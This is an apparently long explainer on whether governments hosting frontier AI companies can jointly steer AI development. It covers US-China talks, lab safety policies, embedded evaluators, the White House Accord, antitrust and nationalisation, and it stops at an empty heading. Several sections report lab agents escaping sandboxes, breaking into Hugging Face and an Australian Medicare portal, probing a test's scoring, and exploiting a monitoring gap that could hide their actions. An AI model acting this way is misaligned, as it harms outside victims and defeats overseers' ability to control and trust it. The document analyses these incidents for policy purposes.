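# Whether the governments that host frontier AI companies can jointly steer AI development

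## Which governments host frontier AI companies, and what steering means

Frontier AI companies, often called labs, train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. About a dozen exist, and most are American or Chinese. The government of the country where a company is based can tax it, license its products, search its offices and, at the extreme, take it over. A few governments therefore have legal power over the development of a technology that people use almost everywhere. It is an open question whether they can use that power jointly to set the pace, direction and safety conditions of AI development and to share its gains. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at both of their meetings in the autumn of 2026 but did not settle the question.

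The question arises because AI can cause harm across borders more easily than governments can enforce their laws across them. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, had hacked into websites. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that these included an Australian government data portal. Australia hosts no frontier company and has little say in how OpenAI trains its agents. Governments that do host frontier companies can slow their own companies but not those in other countries.

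Chatham House, the British policy institute, doubts that the United States has any incentive to bind its AI industry through international agreements, because it can regulate that industry at home. That is a fair point about American companies, but domestic law gives the US government very little control over a model that a Chinese company trains in China and publishes for anyone to download.

### The host governments

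A host government is the government of the state where a frontier AI company is based or does its main work. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told GZERO Media (2023) that having top AI companies gives "host countries" a leading role in talks on standards and governance. She also expected these countries to gain talent and economic activity. Those gains give a host government a reason to regulate the companies lightly.

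The companies at the frontier change, so any list of host governments needs a date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power. The table lists the hosts as of late November 2026, along with four states that host no leading lab but control something essential to the labs.

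| State | Role | Companies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Host | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI) | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Muse Wonder, Grok 4.7 |
| China | Host | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai), Alibaba, Xiaomi | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, Qwen4 Max, MiMo-V2.6 |
| France | Smaller host | Mistral | Mistral Large 4 |
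| Canada | Smaller host | Cohere | Models for governments and regulated industries |
| Britain | Smaller host | Google DeepMind (American parent) | Google's Gemini models |
| Netherlands | Input state | ASML | Lithography machines for the most advanced chips |
| Taiwan | Input state | TSMC | Manufacture of most leading AI chips |
| South Korea | Input state | SK Hynix, Samsung | High-bandwidth memory for AI chips |
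| Japan | Input state | Tokyo Electron and others | Chipmaking equipment and materials |

The rows are far from equal. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that scores models on a composite of tests, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI models in the first five places. Google's best model followed at 50 points and Moonshot's at 46. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that a new Google model and then a new Anthropic one, Claude Fable 5.2, had taken the lead by the end of November. The order changes within weeks, but the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American.

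User votes produce similar results, with more exceptions. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly digest of the Arena voting platform, put the best Chinese model 22nd overall in the last week of November, but Alibaba's Qwen4 Max came ninth for building web pages. There is a separate dispute over how much the gap between American and Chinese models matters for bargaining.

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models, is at least as concentrated. A UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

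Some companies have more than one host government. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law applies to its staff and premises, but its parent company is subject to American law. Cohere agreed in 2026 to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha and run the combined firm from Toronto and Berlin. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* reported that the deal still needed regulators' approval. If it closes, Germany will also become a host.

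Hosting a company also gives a government less control once the company releases a model's weights, or trained parameters. Mistral has released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, so anyone with enough hardware can now run it. The French government can still regulate Mistral, but it cannot recall the model. Several of the leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so the Chinese government faces the same limit.

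Authority is also divided within each host country. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) describes how US states lead on AI regulation while the federal government plays a smaller role. In China, power is more centralised, but local governments do much of the implementing and experimenting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has a settled system for governing frontier AI as a national-security technology. In any negotiation, a promise from one president to another is therefore useful only to the extent that an agency at home can carry it out.

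The input states have indirect leverage over frontier AI. Without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, the American companies would run short of new chips. Both states have moved towards the American side. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains for chips and AI, in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement, as Tanner and colleagues record. The founding declaration is nonbinding, so both remain free to decide otherwise.

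### Five things a government might steer

Steering AI development means deliberately changing its pace, direction, safety conditions, access rules or distribution of gains. A jump in electricity prices may slow the training of new models, but it doesn't count as steering because nobody intended that effect.

Pace is how fast capabilities advance. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", in a post that VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes. She also asked for a ban on artificial superintelligence. That demand is about direction, because the ban would prohibit one kind of system but let work on others continue at any speed.

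Governments can also influence the direction of AI development with money. According to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, the German government has said that it will be an anchor customer for the merged Cohere and that its public purchasing will favour "sovereign AI", meaning systems whose users keep control of their own data and infrastructure. A large buyer with that preference gives developers a reason to build such systems.

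Safety conditions are requirements a company must meet before or while it develops and sells a model. Several American states have passed increasingly similar frontier-safety laws. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) describes the large labs as becoming more open to this state-by-state approach, although they and the Trump administration had argued for a single federal standard.

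Access rules determine who may use the chips and the models. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses that fear losing access to closed American models, according to Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026).

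Steering the distribution of gains means influencing who ends up richer or more capable. A government could do this within its own country by buying shares in an AI company and paying the dividends into a public fund. Between countries, the usual demand is for help building skills and infrastructure, or "capacity-building". Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most UN member governments host no frontier company, and a deal between host governments that covered only safety would not address the other members' main request.

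One measure often affects several of these things at once. The chip rule of November 2026 is about access, but a Chinese lab that loses rented American chips will probably also train its next model more slowly.

### The levers

A government that wants to steer has nine main levers:

- Licensing: companies need a permit to train or release models above a set level of capability or compute.
- Testing before release: officials or outside evaluators examine a model for dangerous capabilities before the public can use it.
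- Export controls: the government restricts sales of chips, chipmaking tools or models to foreigners.
- Procurement: the state, as a large customer, buys only from companies that meet its terms.
- Chip and power supply: the government influences who gets scarce chips, grid connections and sites for data centres.
- Liability: courts make developers pay for the harm that their models cause.
- Tax: the state takes part of the profits, or grants relief for the kinds of work it prefers.
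- Ownership: the state holds shares in a company or takes it over.
- Emergency powers: in a crisis the government orders a company to halt work or hand over a system.

Other governments share some of these tools with hosts. Any state with a sizeable market can use procurement and liability, and can attach conditions to sales, as the European Union does through its AI Act. The input states have export controls. But a government needs jurisdiction over a company or its machines to require training permits, take the company over or issue emergency orders, and mainly hosts have that jurisdiction. Hosts can also push back against outside rules. The Trump administration made trade threats against the EU over its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, and Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* suggests that such threats may affect how far American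 companies comply.

Governments also influence AI companies without using formal powers. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and the British government secured early access to models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its AI Safety Institute. The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology sector, warns that officials can use the same informal channels to coerce companies by threatening regulation or withholding benefits. Voluntary arrangements are quick to make but easy to drop, so they are a weak basis for a promise to another country. The American executive order of June 2026 relies on this kind of arrangement. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

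### Three depths of coordination

Governments coordinate when each adjusts what it does on the understanding that the others will too. Two governments that happen to pass similar testing laws are not coordinating, and neither is a government that cuts off another's chips. But offering chips in return for accepting rules could be the start of coordination. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines a scheme under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

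Governments can coordinate at three levels: they can exchange information, give notice of incidents, or accept limits. Exchanging information is the least demanding. Before the November 2026 summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. In such an exchange, each government chooses what to share, and neither has to make companies change their plans in response to what it learns.

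Giving notice of incidents is harder, because it requires a government to report quickly on something that may embarrass it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such notices. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House and Chinese texts side by side. The White House text refers to "SI incidents", because the Trump administration now officially calls AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese text keeps "AI". A more serious problem is what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder whose comments The Straits Times carried, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will staff each end of the channel.

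Suppose an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid. A channel between the two governments would be useful only if the US government had learned of the break-in and could persuade the Chinese government that nobody had ordered it. Many governments might not learn of such an incident in time. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

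Accepting limits means each government gives up something it could otherwise do or allow, on condition that the other does the same. The clearest case so far is from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant advance in otherwise modest talks. Two years later, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks.

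Both understandings concern how armed forces use AI, and neither restricts what companies may build. Such a restriction would be a far greater sacrifice for the hosts, because each would be holding back its own industry while trying to find out whether the other was doing the same. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

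Governments of countries that produce oil and minerals have been in a similar position. They had legal power over a valuable industry, while a few companies, often foreign, had the skill, capital and customers. Over several decades, many of these governments won a larger share of the income, and some agreed to limit output jointly. Their history is the longest record of what such bargains require and how they break down.

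## The view that AI companies can govern themselves

Governments would have less need to act together if AI companies could steer the technology well enough on their own. Self-governance means companies set their own rules, alone or jointly, without a law requiring them to. President Trump favours this arrangement for American companies. In the autumn of 2026 he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

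The best argument for self-governance is that the companies know the most and can move the fastest. A lab's staff usually work with a model for weeks or months before outsiders have access, so they are well placed to notice if it starts to deceive people or attack other computers. They can stop a training run within days, while a new law takes months and a treaty often takes years. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* also points out that detailed legal rules could quickly go out of date. In 2026, two leading companies did stop work on safety grounds, even though this put them at some disadvantage.

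Competition may help too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

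### How a frontier safety policy works

Most leading labs have written frontier safety policies that link a model's capabilities to safeguards. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's policy requires it to add safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

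The company first sets a threshold, which is a dangerous capability that a model might have. A typical threshold is the ability to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the company uses indirect tests. It may ask the model questions that specialists find hard, or compare how well people plan laboratory work with and without the model's help. If the model has reached the threshold, the company must apply the safeguards the policy lists for that level. Some of these block dangerous requests, and others make it harder for thieves to copy the model's weights.

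Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. Its tests neither showed nor ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and similar weapons, so Anthropic released it with filters for weapons-related requests and with tighter security around the weights.

The weakness of such a policy is that the company sets the threshold, designs the tests and interprets the results. Companies also publish risk reports that explain their reasoning. Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer, says in his commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that these reports often reveal facts that embarrass the labs. But he doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a determined company would find hard to game.

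### What companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped several pieces of work between August and October 2026. Most of it was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The models do these tasks in sandboxes, which are test environments that should have no connection to outside systems.

| Company | What it stopped | What preceded the decision | Duration |
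|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to deploy | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox | Two weeks in August; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and external cyber evaluations | Claude models got into real systems during tests | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 20 September to 1 October |
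| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Shelved |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources into safety work during the August pause. Anthropic described its own pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters relayed The Wall Street Journal's report about GPT-6.1 Astra.

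OpenAI used its September training pause to find and repair security flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into an offline environment and then had its strongest models try to break out, which they did several times. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account, in which agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated between tasks that should have had no contact. An outside regulator would have struggled to run this exercise, because it required OpenAI's most capable models and access to its internal systems.

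These decisions delayed OpenAI only slightly. Its two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and by late November its products included GPT-6.2 Astra, so dropping GPT-6.1 Astra probably set it back by weeks. Both pauses came after a model had escaped, so they are good evidence that a company can react quickly to an accident but weaker evidence that it will hold back before one happens. The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of such restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had the model.

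### Amodei's plan to slow down

On 12 September Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which he believed had made progress drastically faster since the summer. Second, he was alarmed by an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though he did not calculate how likely this was.

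Amodei does not want to halt training. He wants companies to take long enough to make their models safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have done so. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
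2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to do so immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access that day, which is the best recent example of a race to the top. Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei, but according to Outlook India, he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That proposal is much weaker, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside a test at OpenAI, and a later release date would not have stopped them.

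### Break-ins by company agents

The Hugging Face attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

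Anthropic had similar trouble when its Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed and then got into outside organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed three such cases on 30 July, from tests going back to April, and a fourth in September.

OpenAI's agents also broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of that breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

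These cases weaken the claim that companies see the risks first. Hugging Face reported the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and some of Anthropic's cases came to light only months later. OpenAI could stop its own training in a day or so, but the Australian government waited at least ten days to hear about a break-in at a public portal. A company has good reasons to fix its sandbox quickly but weaker reasons to tell the victims quickly, because the news damages its reputation and may lead to lawsuits.

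### The argument that self-governance has limits

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, asks whether it should police itself at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he also points out that Anthropic is winning that race. The argument for limits does not depend on whether executives are sincere. It has four premises:

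1. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals.
2. Outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping its own rules.
3. Nothing binds a company that changes its mind.
4. Companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

If all four premises are true, companies will pause briefly after accidents but will not hold back for long while their competitors keep going. The companies have a reply to each premise, some better than others.

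### A lone pause and the pressure of rivals

Changes to Anthropic's policy are strong evidence that competition affects a company's safety commitments. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Few companies are likely to hold such a lead for long, because model rankings change often.

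Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, to act on its principles. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. Amodei also argues that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do the safety work without losing their commercial advantage. That is true if all the important rivals take part, so it supports collective action more than self-governance.

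Anthropic now has public shareholders as well as rivals to think about. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares rose more than 34% on the first day, valuing the company at around $2 trillion.

On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that the listing had strengthened the company's finances. More cash makes a pause easier to survive. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests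 against a stated public purpose. They may put safety ahead of profit in a particular case, but they are not obliged to.

But the new shareholders paid a price based on expectations of very fast growth. Before the listing, Karpf noted that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The listing is too recent to show how investors would react to a pause that reduced sales.

### Letting outsiders check

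The companies' main answer to the problem of checking is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Amodei compares this with banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside large banks, but those supervisors have legal authority that embedded evaluators lack.

Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using a model internally, long before the public can. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would gain from wider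 access, but the Hugging Face incident, which happened well before any final test, supports its argument.

Anthropic was the first AI company to let evaluators in. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), said on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers or the architecture of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may redact passages only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance, and METR can tell the public if it thinks the redactions go too far.

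These terms resolve much of the worry about secrecy. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is less convincing. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent of the companies they assess, but it will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they examine.

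OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and welcomes OpenAI's decision to sign the agreements voluntarily. But he concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating to the looser commitments it made later that month at the White House, though he hopes the pilot will lead to more.

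Evaluators also need company staff who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to embedding external assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to evaluators. If so, evaluators will learn less than they should from access to documents and tools, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

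Outside checks have already proved useful. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The next day, OpenAI announced that it had resumed frontier training on 1 October. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word about the repairs, and did not receive it until three weeks after training had resumed.

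Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes making the checks more precise by having companies state specific safety claims. Evaluators would try to verify or disprove each claim and publish the result. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Evaluators have no power to make a company stop training, even though they can tell the public that it has broken its rules.

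### The White House Accord

Anthropic's change to its scaling policy shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge when circumstances change. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document dated 29 September 2026, tests whether companies behave differently when they pledge publicly, together and in front of a president. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that several others attended the meeting without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

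Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, covering areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

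The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to National Law Review, the accord creates no penalties, certification process or role for a supervising agency. The accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI audits, but the gap she describes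 is real.

A more basic gap in the accord is that none of its four layers limits capability or pace, or names a situation in which a company must stop. The layers all concern whether a company's controls work as the company intends. An auditor could find that a lab's monitoring worked perfectly even while the lab trained a model that nobody knew how to control.

The companies have made slow but visible progress since September. OpenAI presented its November agreements with assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. Anthropic's work with METR also fits the accord, although Amodei had promised it more than two weeks before the signing. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the six companies in early December to set dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31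 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the same January date.

If all six companies hire credible auditors on time, the accord will have spread a practice that only two of them had previously pledged. They would face no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump has set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which means about the start of February, just after the companies' last deadline.

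Some laws bind the companies. American consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive claims, so a company that lies about its safety practices takes a legal risk. California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a document it is free to change.

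### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

American antitrust law makes it hard for companies to slow down together, which is the obvious way for them to avoid losing ground. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a pact between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products, and each company would save the expense of trying to beat the others. A court might well see the agreement as a pact to limit output.

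A safety motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

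A slowdown creates antitrust risk when companies agree on it among themselves. A company that pauses alone does not break antitrust law, and neither do companies that obey a statute requiring all of them to pause. Joint safety testing and information-sharing carry much less legal risk, since courts normally weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. Even so, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter companies from clearly beneficial cooperation.

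The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on the effects of AI, has raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The companies can meet under the White House Accord to discuss standards, but the Accord is voluntary and cannot exempt them from antitrust law.

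A government could remove the antitrust obstacle in several ways. The Justice Department can review a plan and state that it does not intend to sue, although private plaintiffs still could. The president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also pass an exemption for AI safety. In an earlier paper, Felstead looks for reforms that would allow safety cooperation while keeping the core principles of competition law. A broad exemption would be risky, because companies could use safety meetings to divide up markets or keep out newcomers. Officials would have to approve the terms and monitor how the companies used them, so even a slowdown that the companies designed would depend on the government.

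### Companies that ask for government help

Some of the companies have reached a similar conclusion. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues for democratic decisions about frontier AI and lists government resources that no private company can match, including classified intelligence, expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the ability to work with other governments. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", companies and some of their employees also ask for government help, including limits on the companies themselves.

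Amodei has made the most detailed requests. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and for government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. That suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But an objection to particular rules gives no reason to trust the companies to manage without any.

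In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Such a law would apply to every frontier company in the United States, so none would lose ground to an American rival by obeying it, but it would not bind the labs in China.

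## The view that each government should steer its own companies

Supporters of national steering say that a government can bind every domestic lab at once, and can fine or prosecute a company that breaks a rule. Its intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers and weapons programmes that a lab cannot find out. In a democracy, it answers to voters, who have no say in who runs OpenAI. It can also act without waiting for a rival government to agree.

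Good recent evidence supports the claim about speed. On a Friday evening in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, and within hours nobody could use them. The case also shows what can go wrong when a government has the power to act but no settled procedure for using it.

### Gradual control and outright nationalisation

Nationalisation usually means that the state takes over a company's ownership and management. Its appeal in AI is that a single public owner could halt dangerous work, guard the model weights and ignore short-term profits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would end up running one national AI project, much like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

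In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expect the government to gain control more gradually, while private investors keep the companies. They list thirteen sets of policy levers. The mildest include monitoring and placing government liaison officers inside the labs. Stronger ones include approval of large training runs, security clearances for researchers and checks on customers. The strongest include appointing directors and buying a majority of the shares. Officials would use whichever combination met their security concerns, and would take over a company only as a last resort.

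Their scenarios illustrate how the combinations might work. In one, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers by offering enormous salaries. The US government responds by restricting the travel of key staff, placing liaison officers in the labs and paying for joint research. In another, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI model makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys the whole company and bans similar private research. Cheng and Katzke do not claim that either scenario is likely.

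They doubt a general takeover mainly because it would end the competition that helped put American labs ahead, and because it would be extremely expensive and hard to defend in court. The objection about expense has grown stronger since 2024, as buying Anthropic alone at its stock-market value would now cost roughly a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. The term "soft nationalisation" is loose, however, because it includes measures such as a duty to report incidents, which is ordinary regulation and much lighter than what banks face.

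The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* applies a similar idea to both governments. It predicts that American control will grow in stages. Officials would first use reports and model tests to see what the labs are doing, then attach conditions to training and release, and then draw the labs into classified work and government supply contracts. A takeover would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred. The essay names four events that could speed up this process: a model with an alarming new capability, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

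A Cairo Review essay argues that the Chinese government has little need to nationalise its AI labs because it already has so many ways to direct private companies. Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could do this overnight, which the essay calls partly true but misleading. Beijing also has a reason to hold back, since a lab that answered mainly to bureaucrats could lose the young engineers, open research and paying customers it depends on. Even in a crisis over Taiwan, the essay predicts, Beijing would tighten licensing, party supervision and control over computing power before any formal takeover.

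The two governments therefore risk opposite mistakes. China may gradually give its labs so many directions that they fall behind. The United States may leave its labs alone until an emergency forces officials to improvise, as they did with the order to Anthropic in June 2026.

### How the US government took two models offline

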